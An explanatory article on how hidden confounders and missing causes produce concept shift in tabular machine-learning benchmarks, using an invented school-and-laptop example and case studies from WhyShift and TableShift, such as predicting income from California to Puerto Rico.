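# Hidden confounders as a source of spurious correlations in tabular machine-learning benchmarks

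## How an unmeasured variable makes correlations change between environments

In machine learning, a hidden confounder is an unrecorded variable that influences both a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. School quality is a typical example because it affects both whether a pupil passes an exam and many things that an education database does record, such as attendance, class size or equipment. A model can therefore predict exam results fairly well from columns that reflect school quality, even though no column records it directly. The predictions often get worse in places where good schools are rarer, or where school quality affects the recorded variables differently.

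Tabular machine learning works with data in rows and columns, such as surveys, school registers and hospital files. Each row is one person or case. The column to predict is the outcome, Y, and the recorded columns that a model may use to predict it are the features, X (many papers call them covariates). An environment is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one state, one school or one group of insured patients. Researchers use benchmarks, which are shared datasets with common rules for training and scoring, to test how well a model trained in some environments predicts in others that were held out of training. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new rows from the training environments, out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on rows from the held-out environments, and the shift gap is the difference between them.

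### Laptops and exam results

The mechanism is easiest to follow in an invented example, because in a real dataset nobody can look up the hidden variable.

Suppose that half the pupils in a region attend good schools and half attend weak ones. In good schools, 80% of pupils pass the final exam and 90% own a laptop. In weak schools, 40% pass and 20% own a laptop. Laptops have no effect on the exam, and within each type of school, owners and non-owners pass at the same rate. The table has one feature, laptop ownership, and one outcome, the exam result, but no column for the school.

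Out of 1,000 pupils, 550 own a laptop, 450 of them in good schools and 100 in weak ones. Of these owners, 360 in good schools and 40 in weak schools pass, a pass rate of 72.7% (400 of 550). Of the 450 pupils without a laptop, 50 attend good schools, where 40 of them pass, and 400 attend weak schools, where 160 pass, so their pass rate is 44.4% (200 of 450). A model trained on this table learns to predict that owners pass and everyone else fails. This is correct for the 400 owners who pass and the 250 non-owners who fail, or 65% of the pupils. Without the laptop column, the best prediction is that everyone passes, which is correct for only 60%, so the column improves accuracy on these data.

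School quality is the hidden confounder here. The correlation between laptops and passing is spurious, meaning that it does not come from one affecting the other and that it can change between environments. It would hold just as well in a million rows from the same region, so "spurious" does not mean a fluke of a small sample. Machine-learning authors often define the word by the instability alone. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls a correlation spurious when one does not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes spurious correlations as misleading heuristics that work for most training examples but not for all.

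Besides confounding, *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) names selection bias and reverse causation as sources of unstable associations. Selection bias arises when the variables under study affect which rows enter the table. In reverse causation, the outcome influences the feature, as it would if parents bought laptops to reward their children for passing.

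### An average over hidden groups

Write u for the value of the hidden variable (good school or weak school), x for a value of the feature, and put a subscript e on every quantity that may differ between environments. The law of total probability then gives the outcome's distribution at x as an average over the hidden groups:

> P_e(Y | x) = Σ_u P(Y | x, u) · P_e(u | x)

The factor P(Y | x, u) has no subscript. It is the pass rate inside each kind of school, and the example assumes that this rate is the same everywhere. The other factor, P_e(u | x), is a weight: the share of good and of weak schools among the pupils with feature value x. Bayes' rule takes the weight apart:

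> P_e(u | x) = P_e(x | u) · P_e(u) / P_e(x)

Environments can differ in P_e(u), how common each kind of school is, or in P_e(x | u), the share of pupils in each kind of school who own a laptop. These two quantities determine the denominator.

In the training region, 450 of the 550 laptop owners attend good schools, a weight of 81.8%, so the formula gives a pass rate of 0.8 × 0.818 + 0.4 × 0.182 = 0.727, which matches the count. For pupils without a laptop, the weight of good schools is 11.1%, and the formula gives 0.444. A model trained only on laptop ownership and exam results can learn these two averages, but not the school-specific pass rates or the weights. When the weights change, the true averages change too, but the model still predicts the old ones.

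Recent papers write the formula in slightly different notation. In *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) write it as an expectation over the confounder, and list socioeconomic factors, demographic characteristics and institutional policies as possible confounders. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) study data that arrive over time and call the phenomenon "confounder drift". They prove that when only the distribution of the confounder changes, P(Y | X) may change, but the effect of setting X to some value, at a given value of the confounder, stays the same. In their example, severely ill patients are more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover, so a change in how many patients are severely ill alters the association between treatment and recovery,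 even if the treatment works as well as before.

Barboza and colleagues also caution that the overall result of an intervention depends on the confounder's distribution. If a ministry gave every pupil in the training region a laptop, 60% would pass, while in a region with 5% of pupils in good schools, 42% would pass. The laptops have no effect in either region, but comparing the two programmes without accounting for the schools would make it seem that they do.

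### Rarer good schools, or laptops in other hands

In the second region, 5% of pupils attend good schools and everything else is as before. Only 45 of every 235 laptop owners come from good schools, so the weight falls from 81.8% to 19.1% and the owners' pass rate falls to 47.7%. The rule "owners pass, the others fail" is right 56.9% of the time there. Predicting that everybody fails would be right slightly more often, 58% of the time.

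In a third region, half the pupils again attend good schools, but laptops go mainly to pupils at weak schools, perhaps because a charity provides them. Ownership is 20% in good schools and 90% in weak ones. Of the pupils who own laptops, 47.3% pass, compared with 75.6% of those who don't. The correlation has reversed, and the rule is right for only 37% of pupils, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

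| | Training region | Few good schools | Laptops mostly in weak schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils in good schools | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| Ownership in good / weak schools | 90% / 20% | 90% / 20% | 20% / 90% |
| Pupils who own a laptop | 55% | 23.5% | 55% |
| Pupils who pass | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| Owners who pass | 72.7% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| Others who pass | 44.4% | 40.3% | 75.6% |
| Rule is right | 65% | 56.9% | 37% |

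The rule is almost equally accurate in the two new regions for pupils who have laptops. For pupils without laptops, it still predicts reasonably well in the region where good schools are rare, but it is wrong about three quarters of them in the region where the charity has worked.

Splitting the accuracy by school explains why. With the original pattern of ownership, the rule is right for 74% of pupils in good schools and 56% in weak ones. A change in how common good schools are only reweights these two figures, so accuracy cannot drop below 56% however rare good schools become. It can also go up: in a region with 95% of pupils in good schools the rule would be right 73% of the time. A change in who owns the laptops alters the two figures themselves, to 32% and 42% in the third region, and accuracy can then fall much further. Nor can rarity alone reverse the correlation here. As long as good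 schools have more laptops than weak ones, an owner is likelier than a non-owner to come from a good school, and the gap between their pass rates shrinks towards zero as one kind of school disappears. (This depends on there being just two kinds of school. With three or more, a change in their frequencies can reverse a correlation too.)

Hidden confounding shift usually refers to the change in frequency, where the confounder's distribution differs between environments. Formal treatments often assume that nothing else differs. Prashant and colleagues let the confounder's distribution change between training and test, but assume that the joint distribution of features and outcome at each value of the confounder stays the same. The charity breaks that assumption, so a guarantee based on it would not cover the third region.

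*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) compares the two disturbances in a simulation. The outcome is the sum of an unobserved cause, an observed cause and noise. Another feature has no effect on the outcome but depends on both causes. This makes it a proxy, a recorded variable that carries information about a hidden one, as laptops do for school quality. When Zuo and Wang shifted the mean of the unobserved cause, the models with and without the proxy both became less accurate, but the model with the proxy still did better. When they added enough noise to the proxy itself, the model with the proxy did worse than the one without it. Their equations allow a rough calculation for a model trained on undisturbed data, in which every source of randomness has a variance of 1. Its mean squared error is 1.5 with the proxy and 2 without. Adding noise to the proxy removes that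 advantage once the added noise has a variance above 2.

### Three kinds of shift at once

Researchers usually sort differences between environments by the part of the distribution that changes. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the features, P(X). Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, P(Y). Concept shift, which some papers call "Y|X-shift", is a change in the outcome's distribution given the features, P(Y | X).

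In the region with few good schools, all three shifts occur together. One hidden change lowers laptop ownership from 55% to 23.5%, the pass rate from 60% to 42%, and the pass rate among owners from 72.7% to 47.7%. This is a problem for methods that use narrower definitions of shift, which require one part of the distribution to stay fixed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists P(Y | X) as the fixed part under covariate shift and P(X | Y) as the fixed part under label shift.

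*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) uses causal diagrams to explain those stable parts. If the hidden variable influences only the features, and the features influence the outcome, then P(Y | X) stays the same when the environment shifts. If it influences only the outcome, and the outcome influences the features, then P(X | Y) stays the same. If it influences both features and outcome, either distribution can change. The joint distribution of features and outcome given the hidden variable still stays the same, but it is of no direct use to anyone without data on that variable. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) adds that when P(X) and P(Y | X) change together, a remedy designed for only one of these changes does not deal with the combination.

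The charity's region is the opposite case. Laptop ownership is 55% and the pass rate is 60%, both as in training. Only the connection between them has changed, so this is pure concept shift. Someone checking the incoming feature data would find nothing unusual, and would learn of the problem only when the exam results arrived. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports an extreme version of this in a test of a monitor for tabular foundation models (neural networks already trained on many tables). The test reassigned the outcome classes of the evaluation rows and left the features unchanged. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, yet on nine of ten datasets the monitor's detection score stayed within 0.03 of its value for data with no shift. Real shifts are rarely that severe, but no monitor that works without outcomes can detect a shift that leaves the feature data unchanged.

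### Missing causes that are not confounders

A missing cause is an unrecorded variable that influences the outcome. Hidden confounders are missing causes that also influence the features. Many missing causes don't influence the features, but they can still produce concept shift.

Suppose that some regions send their exam papers to a strict marking board, which passes 20 percentage points fewer pupils in both kinds of school. The board has nothing to do with laptops. In a region that matches the training region in every other way, owners now pass 52.7% of the time and the others 24.4%. P(Y | X) has changed for everybody. In the formula, v takes the place of u for the marking board, and because the board is independent of laptop ownership its weight no longer depends on x:

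> P_e(Y | x) = Σ_v P(Y | x, v) · P_e(v)

The damage looks different from the damage a confounder does. The difference between owners and non-owners is still 28.3 points, and the rule is right 63% of the time, hardly less than before. The predicted probabilities, however, are all 20 points too high, which would matter a great deal to someone who used them to decide how many places to reserve in a remedial class. (A board that was harsher on weak schools than on good ones would change the difference too.)

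A measured change in P(Y | X) may come from a hidden confounder, from a missing cause unrelated to the features, or from a real change in how the features affect the outcome, so the change alone is not evidence of confounding. Barboza and colleagues give drug resistance as an example of a real change, since the same dose comes to have a weaker effect on the same patient. They also point out that when the confounder is unobserved, observational data alone cannot establish that the causal effect stayed the same.

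Restricting a model to features known to influence the outcome removes the laptop column and others like it, but does not protect against the effect of the marking board. Zuo and Wang derive this from the same averaging formula. Even if every feature in the model is a true cause of the outcome, its relation to the outcome can vary between environments if another cause is missing and the distribution of that cause, given the recorded causes, varies.

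### Why tables may be more exposed than images

Concept shift of this sort requires a variable that helps determine the outcome but is missing from the input. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* that tables are therefore more exposed to it than images. People usually label an image by looking at it, so the image contains most of what determined the label. In a table, the columns record only some of the reasons a person falls ill or earns a certain income. Lifestyle and socioeconomic status are the paper's examples of unrecorded influences on disease. Concept shift accounted for most of the large accuracy losses they measured in tables, but they only conjecture that missing features are the reason.

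Arjovsky and colleagues had discussed the labelling point earlier, in an imaginary dialogue between two students at the end of their paper. One student argues that if annotators label pictures almost deterministically, and in the same way in every environment, then P(Y | X) stays stable and ordinary training should do well. The other gives the example of an X-ray image whose label is the result of a tumour biopsy on the same patient, so the label does not come from the image. The origin of the label therefore seems to matter more than the format of the data, and most outcomes in tabular benchmarks, like the biopsy result, come from a source other than the input.

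Image models are still vulnerable to spurious correlations. Arjovsky and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green so that the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment, where guessing gives 50%. The charity's laptops example shows the same effect in a weaker form. Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, mostly the matching ones. Their ordinary model had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background.

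But in both collections, the pictures still contain the information a better model would need. A version of the digit model without access to colour scored 73.0% in the test environment, close to the 75% maximum possible from shape alone, since a quarter of the labels were randomly flipped. The laptop table, by contrast, has no other column from which a better model could infer the school.

### The training methods that benchmarks compare

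Practitioners train most models by empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools the rows of all training environments and minimizes the average error. ERM uses any column that lowers this error, whatever the reason for the column's correlation with the target. In the laptop table, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities is 0.240 without the laptop column and 0.220 with it, so ERM uses the column.

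For tables, ERM is usually done with boosted trees. A decision tree sorts rows by questions about their features and assigns a number to each final group. The best-known implementation of boosted trees is XGBoost (Chen and Guestrin, 2016), which predicts with a sum of many trees. Training adds the trees one at a time, choosing each to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. Of the 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle published on its blog during 2015, 17 used XGBoost.

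Several methods try to improve on ERM by using information about which environment each example came from, which ERM discards when it pools the data. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), from Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for a transformation of the features for which the same final predictor is optimal in every training environment. On the coloured digits, it reached 66.9% accuracy in the test environment. V-REx, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), penalizes the variance of the error across training environments, which favours models that do about equally well in all of them. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, minimizes the highest group error instead of the average error. The groups can be environments, or combinations such as waterbirds on land. IRM and V-REx are called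 invariance methods because they look for a relation between features and outcome that holds in every training environment, which group DRO does not require.

The possible gain from these methods depends on how the training environments differ. If every training region had the same mix of schools and the same pattern of ownership, the data would not show that the laptop column is unstable. *From Approximation to Emergence* states this limit for shortcut features in general. If the training data combined the original region and the charity's region in equal parts, the two opposite correlations would cancel. Owners and non-owners would both pass exactly 60% of the time, and even a model trained with plain ERM would not rely on laptops.

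The hardest pair of regions for an invariance method is the original one and the one where good schools are rare. The pass rate among laptop owners is 72.7% in the original region and 47.7% in the other, which would justify discarding the laptop column. Without that column, the method can only predict a single pass rate for everybody, and that rate also differs between the regions, at 60% and 42%. No relation between the recorded feature and the outcome is the same in both regions, because the share of good schools changed and the table has no column for it.

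## Predicting income across US states

When a prediction task is based on a real survey, researchers can sometimes add a column that the task lacks. The American Community Survey, a yearly household survey by the US Census Bureau, records far more about each person than any one benchmark task uses. In 2023, Liu and colleagues added the survey's record of how well each person speaks English to an income prediction task that had left it out. This removed most of the shift gap between California and Puerto Rico but made no significant difference to the gap between California and South Dakota.

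### The income task and the WhyShift benchmark

Ding, Hardt, Miller and Schmidt derived the income task from the survey's public files in 2021. The task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. The version that Liu and colleagues use has 1,599,229 rows from 51 environments (the 50 states and Puerto Rico) and nine features, including age, sex, education, occupation and weekly working hours. The threshold is the same everywhere, although pay and the cost of living vary. The local pay level therefore affects the outcome but is missing from the features. A model trained on a single state has little chance of learning this effect, because the pay level hardly varies within its training data.

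This task belongs to WhyShift, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues built from five datasets. The other four tasks are to predict whether a person has changed address, whether they have public health insurance, how severe a traffic accident is, and whether a taxi ride lasts longer than 30 minutes. WhyShift has 22 settings, each with one source environment for training and one or more target environments for testing. Liu and colleagues focus on seven of these settings and one target environment in each.

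Most settings compare places because shifts between demographic groups turned out to be mild. Liu and colleagues measured this with relative regret, the percentage by which a source-trained model's error rate on the target exceeds that of the best model trained on the target itself. If the error rates are 30% and 20%, relative regret is 50%. Relative regret was small in five popular tests of demographic groups, where a model might train on white men and predict for non-white women.

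Liu and colleagues ran 22 training methods with 200 configurations each (a configuration fixes choices such as tree depth) and evaluated more than 86,000 model configurations in all. The methods include logistic regression, a simple neural network, XGBoost and two other tree ensembles, five versions of distributionally robust optimization, and several techniques for rebalancing the data or making predictions fairer. Tree ensembles were competitive on the target in six of the seven settings, but they lost about as much accuracy between source and target as other methods did. The robust methods did well in some settings and badly in others. Using target data to choose configurations improved both the tree ensembles and the robust methods.

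None of the 22 methods is an invariance method, because those need several training environments and each WhyShift setting has only one source. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) omits them from its comparison for the same reason. WhyShift therefore provides no evidence on whether IRM or V-REx would have narrowed these gaps.

The preprint of the same work, *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), has several versions. The first, from July 2023, covers the same 22 methods and 86,000 configurations as the conference paper but, unlike that paper, also reports the drop from California to South Dakota in detail. According to the abstract of a July 2024 revision, which gives 60,000 configurations, robust methods do no better than ordinary ones, and the choice of model class and configuration matters more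 than the details of the robust objective.

### How DISDE divides a drop in accuracy

When accuracy falls in a new state, the people may be different, or people with the same recorded features may have different incomes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduced a method, DISDE, that divides the drop between the two. (Namkoong is an author of WhyShift as well.)

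The difficulty is that a comparison of P(Y | X) between two environments only makes sense for kinds of people that both contain. DISDE therefore constructs a shared feature distribution, S. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of the feature values x in source and target, then the shared frequency is

> s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is high where both environments have many such people and low where either has few. Now take one model, trained on the source, and write R_P(x) for its error rate on source rows with features x and R_Q(x) for its error rate on target rows with the same features. The rise in error from source to target splits into three steps:

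> E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first step replaces the source population with the shared one and keeps the source's relation between features and outcome. The middle step keeps the shared population and switches to the target's relation. The last step switches to the target population. In DISDE, the first and last steps count as covariate shift and the middle step as concept shift. The sum is exact because the intermediate terms cancel.

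DISDE cannot sample from S directly, so it reweights the source and target rows. A classifier learns to tell the two groups apart by their features. If the groups are the same size, each row's weight is proportional to the classifier's probability that the row comes from the other group. The weighted averages of the model's errors on source and target rows then estimate E_S[R_P] and E_S[R_Q], respectively.

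The laptop example can be worked by hand. The source is the original region, and the target is the region with few good schools. Laptop owners make up 55% of pupils in the source, 23.5% in the target and, by the formula, 36.8% of the shared distribution. The rule "owners pass, the others fail" has an error rate of 35.0% in the source. The first step raises it to 38.1%, the second raises it to 44.7%, and the third lowers it to 43.1%. The second step measures concept shift, which accounts for 6.6 of the 8.1 points, or 81%. The other two measure covariate shift, which accounts for the remaining 1.5. Both shifts result from one hidden change, in the frequency of good schools.

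DISDE would attribute the entire drop in performance to concept shift in both the charity's region and the region with the strict marking board. Even a 100% share for concept shift is therefore not enough to distinguish a confounder from another missing cause.

The definition of S also affects the share. Liu and colleagues mention an alternative, s(x) ∝ min{p(x), q(x)}, which would lower the concept-shift share in the laptop example from 81% to 72%. They report that Cai and colleagues found the qualitative conclusions not very sensitive to this choice in practice. A count of the pairs above some cut-off could be more sensitive.

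Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measures of concept shift have no definite value when the source lacks rows similar to some of the target's. DISDE avoids the undefined comparison by giving such rows no weight in the middle step. Prediction errors on these rows still enter the last step, where they count as covariate shift even if they arise because these people's incomes follow a different pattern. Chen and Xia instead match each source row mainly with nearby target rows and compare outcomes across the matches. They tested this method on enzyme data and two image collections, so it has not yet changed any of the census figures.

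### What the 169 pairs count

Liu and colleagues applied DISDE to XGBoost models on 169 source-target pairs with accuracy drops of more than 8 points. In their introduction, they write that 80% of these drops were "primarily attributed" to concept shift. Later, they report that concept shift explains over half the drop in 87.2% of the pairs and over 60% of the drop in 70.2%. The first preprint version has the same wording.

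According to the appendix, 169 is the number of all pairs, whatever the size of their drop. Income, address changes and insurance have 50 targets each, accidents have 13, and taxi rides and the comparison of insurance across years have three each. The percentages refer only to the pairs with drops above 8 points, and the paper does not give the number of these pairs. It cannot be 169, since 147 of 169 pairs would be 87.0% and 148 would be 87.6%, but the reported figure is 87.2%. The only group sizes up to 169 that can produce both 87.2% and 70.2% are 47, 94 and 141. If there were 47 such pairs, concept shift explained over half the drop in 41 of them and over 60% in 33.

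The 80% figure has no stated cut-off. It lies between the other two figures, so "primarily" may mean a share between 50% and 60%, or the number may be loosely rounded. The 87.2% figure is the better one to use because it is defined.

By any of these counts, concept shift accounted for most of the large drops. But 150 of the 169 pairs come from the same survey and share three source states: California for income, Mississippi for address changes and Nebraska for insurance. Anything peculiar to California therefore affects 50 pairs. The remaining pairs cover accidents, taxis, or insurance in other years. Liu and colleagues list medical data as untested.

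### Source accuracy as a guide to target accuracy

Someone with no data from the target has to choose a model by its accuracy on the source. That works if the models that do best on the source also do best on the target. Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that the two accuracies often follow a straight line. Liu and colleagues plotted one against the other for every method and configuration, and measured the fit of a line by R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for none. The table lists their seven settings, with South Dakota added from the first version of the preprint.

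| Source → target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Income, California → South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.501 |
| Address change, Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Taxi rides, New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Insurance, Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Accidents, California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
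| Insurance, New York 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income, younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

The two settings with little or no concept shift have the best fits, and none of the other six gets much above 0.5. Among those six, the fit does not consistently worsen as the share of concept shift grows. The taxi data have the largest share and the best fit, while the accident data have the smallest share and almost no fit. Both well-fitting settings also stay within one state, so something else about crossing a state border could contribute. *Accuracy on the line* clearly fails for some tables, but *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found a strong linear trend on other tasks, and eight hand-picked pairs are too few to show how quickly the trend weakens as concept shift grows.

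Liu and colleagues created the younger-to-older setting artificially, by resampling Californians to increase covariate shift. Among the natural shifts, covariate shift was prominent only in the comparison across years. People aged up to 25 make up 80% of the source and 20% of the target. DISDE attributed none of the 11.2-point drop to concept shift. The accompanying software package, *WhyShift*, also lists a more extreme version, with a 90% split, as covariate shift.

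The design guarantees this result, so it is weaker evidence than Liu and colleagues take it to be. They conclude that it confirms that unobserved economic factors stay fairly constant within a state. However, the samples were selected by age, which is one of the features, and selecting rows by a feature cannot change the outcome's distribution given the features. Many causes of Californian incomes are unrecorded, but among people with the same recorded features, these causes have the same distribution in both samples. The result does show that DISDE can recognize a pure covariate shift.

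The drop is also larger than the one between California and Puerto Rico, so covariate shift can reduce performance just as much. Part of the drop may be unavoidable. Few people under 25 earn more than $50,000, so their outcomes are easy to predict, and outcomes in an older population would be harder to predict with any model.

### From California to Puerto Rico

In the main case study, Liu and colleagues trained XGBoost on data from 20,000 Californians and tested it in Puerto Rico. The first preprint version gives accuracies of 81.7% and 71.4%, a drop of 10.3 points. The conference paper's chart shows 81.4% and 71.8%, a difference of 9.6 points, but the paper still gives the drop as 10.3. DISDE attributes 89% of the 10.3-point drop, about 9.2 points, to concept shift.

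The California and Puerto Rico samples are similar in some recorded features. White men make up 33% of the sample in California and 35% in Puerto Rico, and non-white women make up 18% and 15%. South Dakota differs much more from California, with 47% white men and 5% non-white women. But incomes in California and Puerto Rico differ widely. In the data, 58.9% of Californians are at or below the income threshold, compared with 73.0% of people in South Dakota and 89.4% in Puerto Rico.

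Only 10.6% of people in the full Puerto Rican sample have incomes above $50,000. If the test rows have the same mix, a rule that places everyone below that threshold is right 89.4% of the time, 18 points better than the California model. The model is wrong about 28.6% of people, so even if it missed every high earner, at least 18% of its predictions would be people with lower incomes whom it placed above $50,000. It therefore predicts high incomes too often in Puerto Rico.

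### Finding the group where the two places differ most

Liu and colleagues then looked for the people whose incomes differ most between the two places, given the same features. Their algorithm starts with the weights from DISDE. It fits one model to the reweighted California rows and another to the reweighted Puerto Rican rows, so that both concentrate on kinds of people common to the two places. For each person it takes the absolute difference between the two predictions. A shallow decision tree then learns to predict the size of this difference from the features, and the questions along its branches describe the groups where the difference is largest. (A decision tree suits this purpose because a split that minimizes the squared error within its two branches also maximizes the difference between their averages.)

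For XGBoost, the tree identified college-educated women aged 31 or over who work between 34.5 and 49.5 hours a week in management, business, finance, law, education or entertainment. For the neural network, it identified a similar group, but with a minimum age of 39 and no restriction on occupation. A California model presumably tends to place these people above the threshold, which would fit the excess of high predictions.

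The algorithm can guide the collection of new data. Liu and colleagues added 250 Puerto Rican rows to the 20,000 from California, chosen either at random or only from the group the algorithm had found, and retrained five ordinary methods. The rows from the group raised accuracy in Puerto Rico more than the random rows did. The result was the same with 100, 200 and 300 rows. The paper shows the accuracies only in a chart, without printing the numbers.

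The approach needs more than 250 labelled rows, though, because the algorithm needs outcomes from Puerto Rico to find the group. The case study assumes 4,000 rows from the target places after deployment. With small samples, XGBoost and LightGBM, another tree method, overfitted the Puerto Rican data, so Liu and colleagues had to use a random forest instead. They present the case study as an illustration, not a rigorous analysis.

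### Adding English ability

The professions in that group need communication skills, and people in Puerto Rico mainly speak Spanish. Liu and colleagues therefore suspected that English ability was the missing column, and added it from the survey's original files. In the first preprint version, accuracy with the extra feature was 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico. The drop between them shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, and the part due to concept shift became much smaller. The other methods also improved in Puerto Rico, so the result is probably not specific to XGBoost.

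The model still predicts Puerto Rican incomes poorly, even with a gap of 2.1 points. It misclassifies 20.3% of people, nearly twice the 10.6% error of a rule that predicts everybody is below the threshold. The same kind of rule misclassifies 41.1% of people in California, so Puerto Rico should be easier to predict, and a good model would be more accurate there. Relative regret would reveal this problem, but the shift gap does not, because it compares the model's accuracy in Puerto Rico with its accuracy in California instead of with what is possible in Puerto Rico.

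The column adds only 0.1 points of accuracy in California, compared with 8.3 in Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues suggest, "roughly speaking", that once English ability is known, the relation between features and income is similar in the two places. The same accuracies could have another explanation. In an invented example, 60% of Californian graduates with good English earn more than $50,000 but only 30% of those with poor English do, while in Puerto Rico the figures are 20% and 15%. A model trained on California data with the extra column would predict a low income for graduates with poor English, which would be correct for 85% of those in Puerto Rico. If most people there reported poor English, accuracy would rise sharply, even though English makes little difference to pay in Puerto Rico and the relation between features and income differs considerably between the two places. The column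 would help mainly by indicating that someone lives where pay is lower.

One could use the survey data to tell the two explanations apart by comparing incomes in California and Puerto Rico among people with the same features and level of English. If the suggestion is right, the rates should be nearly equal at each level of English, whereas in the invented example they would not be.

### Confounder or missing cause

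English ability is a hidden confounder in the original task only if it influences both income and at least one of the nine features. It most plausibly influences occupation. Someone who speaks little English is unlikely to become a lawyer in Los Angeles, and language can also affect pay within an occupation. Given this background knowledge, English ability probably confounds the relationship between occupation and income in California. Its relation to education is less clear, since schooling also improves people's English. To the extent that it does, English ability mediates the effect of education on income rather than confounding it.

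The experiment does not test any of this. It shows that adding a column missing from the task makes the California model much more accurate in Puerto Rico, but the column would be just as useful if English affected income without affecting occupation. It could even help as a proxy for something else, such as where a person grew up or the local pay level. Liu and colleagues write cautiously in the case study that the missing feature "may be one cause" of the concept shift, although in their introduction they refer to collecting an "unobserved confounder". The accuracies support at most the label "missing cause", and even that relies on the plausible assumption that English affects pay.

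The repair does not work for every pair of states. In South Dakota, according to the first preprint version, 65% of the 9.9-point drop, or about 6.4 points, came from concept shift, and adding English ability brought no significant improvement. This is consistent with the explanation for Puerto Rico, because a missing variable can only account for a gap between two places if its distribution differs between them. The 6.4 points remain unexplained, though lower pay is a reasonable guess, since a larger share of South Dakotans than Californians fall below the income threshold. A state's pay level could cause concept shift without influencing any individual's education, age or occupation.

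Liu and colleagues also chose English ability after seeing where the California model went wrong, and they already knew that Puerto Rico's language was different. This is a sensible way to repair a model, but it makes Puerto Rico a favourable case rather than a typical one. The case study tried one column on two of the 169 pairs, and the column helped in one of them.

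## Predicting student success across schools and colleges

Two benchmark tasks closely resemble the invented example of laptops and exam results. One predicts whether a pupil on an online tutoring platform will answer a question correctly, and tests the model in schools it has not seen. The other predicts whether a college has a low completion rate, and tests the model on other kinds of college. In the first task, accuracy falls from about 94% to 59%. Some of the platform's columns record what a pupil did after giving the answer that the model is supposed to predict, which is a simpler explanation for the drop than school quality, the more obvious candidate.

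### How TableShift selects its tasks

Both tasks belong to TableShift, a benchmark that Gardner, Popović and Schmidt introduced in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. It has 15 tasks from finance, education, public policy, health care and civic participation, each with a yes-or-no outcome. The datasets had to be public, documented and real rather than simulated, with features of mixed types and at least 1,000 rows. Tuned tree models also had to show a statistically significant shift gap on each task.

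That last requirement limits what one can conclude from the benchmark. Where earlier research suggested a natural way to divide the data, Gardner and colleagues used that division if the gap was at least one percentage point. Otherwise they held out each candidate environment in turn and chose the one with the largest gap. Dividing the sepsis data by hospital produced no gap, for example, so they divided the patients by length of stay instead. TableShift therefore can't be used to estimate how often models fail in new places, and its gaps are probably larger than typical ones.

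### Label shift and the 99% figure

Gardner and colleagues trained 19 methods and tuned each for 100 trials. They chose the final version of each method using only data from the training environments. No method consistently beat boosted trees. Across all tasks and methods, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy had a correlation of 0.81.

This trend is compatible with the poor fits in WhyShift because it mostly reflects differences between tasks. Unemployment is easy to predict in both environments (XGBoost scores 97% and 96%), and hospital readmission is hard in both (65% and 61%). Liu and colleagues instead compared models within a single pair of environments.

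The second main result is that in-distribution accuracy and label shift together explain 99% of the variance in out-of-distribution accuracy. Label shift here is the squared difference between the two environments' shares of positive outcomes. Taken at face value, this result would leave very little for a confounder to explain beyond its effect on how often the outcome occurs. Confounding could still be present, because a hidden confounder can cause label shift, as it did in the region with few good schools. But many other things also cause label shift, so a large gap would not be evidence for a confounder in particular.

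A gap can arise even when the model uses no correlations. One TableShift task predicts whether borrowers will fall seriously behind on a home-equity loan. XGBoost's accuracy falls from 74.5% to 43.1%, and these are exactly the shares of borrowers in the two environments who did not fall behind. The model apparently makes the same prediction for every borrower, so a spurious correlation cannot have caused the 31-point gap.

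The 99% figure is probably too high. An ordinary regression on XGBoost's published accuracies and the published outcome shares gives an R² of only 0.77, and its prediction for the tutoring task is 19 points too high. The same regression gives 0.99 if it has no constant term and variance is measured from zero instead of from the mean, as some statistical software does automatically when there is no constant. Measured that way, in-distribution accuracy alone explains 98% of the variance. Gardner and colleagues pooled all their methods, so their calculation would differ a little, but this seems the most likely source of the 99%. Their simpler finding, a correlation of about 0.7 between label shift and the size of the gap, leaves much more of the variation in the gap to be explained by other causes.

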